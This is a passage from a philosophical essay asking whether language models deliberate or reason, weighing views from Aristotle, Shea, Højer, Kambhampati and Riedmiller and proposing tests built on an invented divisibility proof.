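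The model's search for a proof has this form. The end is to show divisibility by 24, the first means is the pair 4 and 6, and when that fails the model looks for another. Aristotle compares deliberation to the analysis of a geometrical figure. But he doesn't count mathematical inquiry as deliberation, because he thinks people deliberate only about what they can bring about. Nobody can change whether n² − 1 is divisible by 24. On his account, a mathematician can at most deliberate about what to try next, and the same would be true of the model.

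We can check whether the end guides the steps by changing the end. If the user asks instead for a proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 12, the first plan works, because every number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 12. A system that works towards the stated end should keep the plan it rejected before. If it moves on to 8 and 3 anyway because it always does so in such proofs, it is following a routine.

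Neural networks still get their goals from people. In 2022, McClelland observed in *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks* that most networks succeeded because programmers had specified what they should learn, usually to maximise a reward or reduce prediction errors. People, by contrast, represent goals, work towards them under constraints and discuss them with others. He suggested that networks might learn these skills through practice, first in everyday situations and then in mathematics and science. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems has since put part of this proposal into practice.

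A model need not aim at what its training rewards. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers during training, but it doesn't follow that the model represents rewards or wants them. In the proof, the user's question supplies the goal that guides the steps.

Serving another person's end does not by itself rule out deliberation. An accountant who looks for the best way to reduce a client's tax bill is deliberating, although the client chose the goal. But the accountant can also refuse the job. How much the ability to refuse matters depends on whether instrumentalism, the view that all reasons for action concern means to ends, is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, the philosopher Candace Vogler regards it as the default view in her field, although others have repeatedly refuted versions of it. If instrumentalism is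 right, practical reasoning could consist entirely of finding means to given ends. Otherwise, full deliberation may include judging whether an end is worth pursuing, and we learn little about that from success at set problems.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to blackmail an executive and gave ethical reasons, it came closer to judging an action than to finding a way to reach a goal. However, developers train models to refuse such things, so the refusal may show only that training can give a model limits as well as goals.

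### General rules and learned expectations

Someone who learns that Fido is a dog may go straight to the thought that Fido barks. This works because dogs bark, so it doesn't help anyone predict what parrots do. By contrast, anyone who can infer that Abe flies from the premises that all sparrows fly and Abe is a sparrow can reason the same way about meerkats.

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, uses examples like these to distinguish two kinds of computation. A content-specific step tends to lead to true conclusions only because of the particular things it represents, while a non-content-specific step works the same way whatever the subject. He argues that basic deep networks mostly perform content-specific steps, and that people combine both kinds. Content-specific steps are quick but need a lot of training. Non-content-specific steps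 can handle new cases, but the thinker has to search everything it knows for the facts they should be applied to.

Shea's discussion of image networks suggests that reusing the same weights in every loop need not make a looped network's steps general. Image networks apply the same weights at every position in a picture, yet they may respond to one pattern of edges quite differently from another. Similarly, a looped network uses one rule repeatedly, but that rule may itself be a long list of specific responses.

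The recurrent networks that solved much longer prefix sums than they were trained on had probably learned something general, though only about bits. Language models seem to combine general steps with content-specific ones. After Anthropic's researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside Claude, its later layers could apparently use whichever country they received, which is a fairly general operation. But the link from France to Paris is content-specific, because it doesn't help find the capital of China.

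Writing makes general steps easier in one respect, because it makes intermediate results available to later steps. Shea argues that explicit memory, which keeps records separate from the machinery that processes them, makes general procedures especially useful. But explicit memory doesn't guarantee general procedures, because a recurrent network can keep a record of the past and treat it as one more input to a specific response. Shea wrote before reasoning models appeared, although he already cited evidence that some parts of transformers perform fairly general operations, such as tracking which words refer to the same thing.

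In the proof, the model may have switched to 8 and 3 because it had seen the exercise before, which would be content-specific. Rejecting a general claim because of a counterexample is non-content-specific if the model does it equally well with unfamiliar numbers. Mixing the two would not count against deliberation, because people do it too. For example, the driver estimates the time to the landing from her experience of particular roads, but she would conclude that she will miss the ferry in the same way for any ferry.

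### Is it only statistics?

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, denies that language models reason. He finds that most of the definitions of reasoning he surveys mention logical and systematic thinking. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens given the current context. Training adjusts these probabilities to match a body of text, and nothing in training or design forces them to obey logic. Højer concludes that apparent reasoning reflects regularities in the data, and recommends calling it "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample.

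He also proposes two measures of how closely a model follows logic. If κ(·|x) stands for the model's probabilities after a text x, and t is a change that preserves the logic, such as renaming the animals in an argument, then

distance between κ(·|x) and κ(·|t(x)) ≤ ε

If y follows from x by a logical rule, then

κ(y|x) ≥ 1 − δ

A perfectly logical model would have ε and δ equal to 0. Suppose a model judging a valid argument about sparrows gives "valid" a probability of 0.95 and "invalid" 0.05. When a researcher replaces the sparrows with invented animals, the probabilities become 0.80 and 0.20. The two sets of probabilities are 0.15 apart, so ε must be at least 0.15. δ must be at least 0.20 to cover both versions.

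The description as a Markov kernel is correct, but it supports much less than Højer's conclusion. The "current state" is the whole context, and with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens there are about 10⁵¹¹⁴ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens. The next state of any computer with limited memory also depends only on its current state, even when the computer is running a program that checks proofs without error, so a Markov process can still be logical.

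The argument from training is more serious, but the aim of training does not determine which method a network learns. If a general procedure predicts the text best, training for prediction can produce one. Højer expects such consistency to remain approximate, and he is right that nothing guarantees it. The classic experiment on belief and logic showed that people have no such guarantee either, so if reasoning required perfect consistency, people would not reason. If consistency comes in degrees, his two measures are a good way to find out how consistent a particular model is.

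### Is the text only decoration?

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the maze experiments with shuffled traces, warns against treating intermediate tokens as thought. A model can write "but 12 is a counterexample" because proofs often contain such remarks, and the remark may be unrelated to what comes next. He is right that text that looks like thought is not evidence of thought, particularly when training has rewarded correct answers that follow such text.

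But this warning is about how to gather evidence, and it does not show that models cannot deliberate. In the invented case, the evidence comes from changing 12 to 48 and seeing the model keep its step. The warning also weakens one argument for scepticism. If the text is not a reliable record of the processing, useless text does not show that the model failed to deliberate, because the comparison might have happened in the hidden states.

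### Are neural networks System 1 by nature?

Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, argues that neural networks fit the description of System 1 and symbolic programs fit that of System 2. In her view, a network must interact with a System 2 component to behave intelligently. Her opening example is an imagined assistant that adds up a household's receipts. It gets small sums right but gives 66 for 6 + 58, as if it had learned something that only resembles addition. She also reports that Kambhampati and colleagues called what the field has built a "giant pseudo System 1".

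The comparison works best for a single forward pass, which has no opportunity to reconsider. It is weaker for neural networks in general. McClelland points out that "neural network" describes only a system's microstructure, its units and connections. How these form a larger system matters just as much. The brain is also a network of neurons, so anyone who thinks artificial networks cannot support reflective thought has to say which difference from the brain prevents it.

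People who make this claim also tend to assume that quick, automatic processing is associative. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012), who showed people a statement of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then flashed p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice. This made q easier to process. Flashing q did not make p easier to process, although an association should work in both directions. In another study, people were faster and more accurate at judging whether a conclusion followed than at judging whether it was believable. So at least some logical steps are automatic in people.

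The model's reasoning in the invented proof is also close in function to reflective thought as Evans and Stanovich define it. The model uses the written text as working memory, and it proposes a step, examines what would follow from it and withdraws it.

Part of Riedmiller's claim could still be true. Networks may become fully reliable only with an exact tool, such as a calculator or a proof checker, and many people would say the same of themselves.

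### Different words and different predictions

All sides could accept every fact about the invented proof, including what happened when researchers changed the text, and still give different answers:

| Account | Does the model deliberate? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Functional view | Yes | The model changes course whatever the test on 12 shows |
| Taking condition alone | Perhaps | Researchers find, or rule out, a state that represents the test as a reason |
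| Taking condition with responsibility | No | Models can control their reasoning and answer for it |
| Aristotle's account | At most about how to prove the claim | The model takes the same steps whatever it has to prove |
| Reasoning as guaranteed logic | No | A design or training method that enforces consistency |
| Networks as System 1 | No | Long, reliable reasoning without an exact tool |

Some of these answers conflict only in their vocabulary. Højer recommends the word "inference", in the sense of generalising from data, for what language models do. Boghossian says that machines lack inference, but means an action for which a thinker is responsible, so the two need not disagree about the model. Similarly, a functionalist and Højer could agree on every probability the model assigns and still disagree about whether the result should be called reasoning.

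A model that has only learned that 4 and 6 are a familiar trap should do worse with unfamiliar numbers. Researchers could ask whether every number divisible by both 14 and 21 is divisible by 14 × 21 = 294. The answer is no, because 42 is divisible by both but not by 294. A model with a general rule should find such a counterexample about as reliably as it found 12, provided the arithmetic is no harder.

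The taking condition also makes a difference if taking is a real state with effects. Suppose that, after the test on 12, researchers add the fact that the product is always a multiple of 8. Twelve is not a multiple of 8, so it no longer counts against the plan. The plan can now be repaired, because every number divisible by both 6 and 8 is divisible by 24. A model that represented 12 as a reason against the plan should now represent that reason as gone. If its output accepts that 12 is irrelevant but it still rejects the plan because of 12, its reasoning is close to "p, so q, but p does not support q".

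If networks are System 1 by nature, errors should build up as a problem requires more dependent steps, however much the model writes, unless an exact tool corrects them. On the opposing view, a model could learn to check its own steps well enough to keep the error rate low. To test these views, researchers would have to give models long problems without a calculator, a programming tool or an outside vote, and measure how often the models catch their own mistakes.
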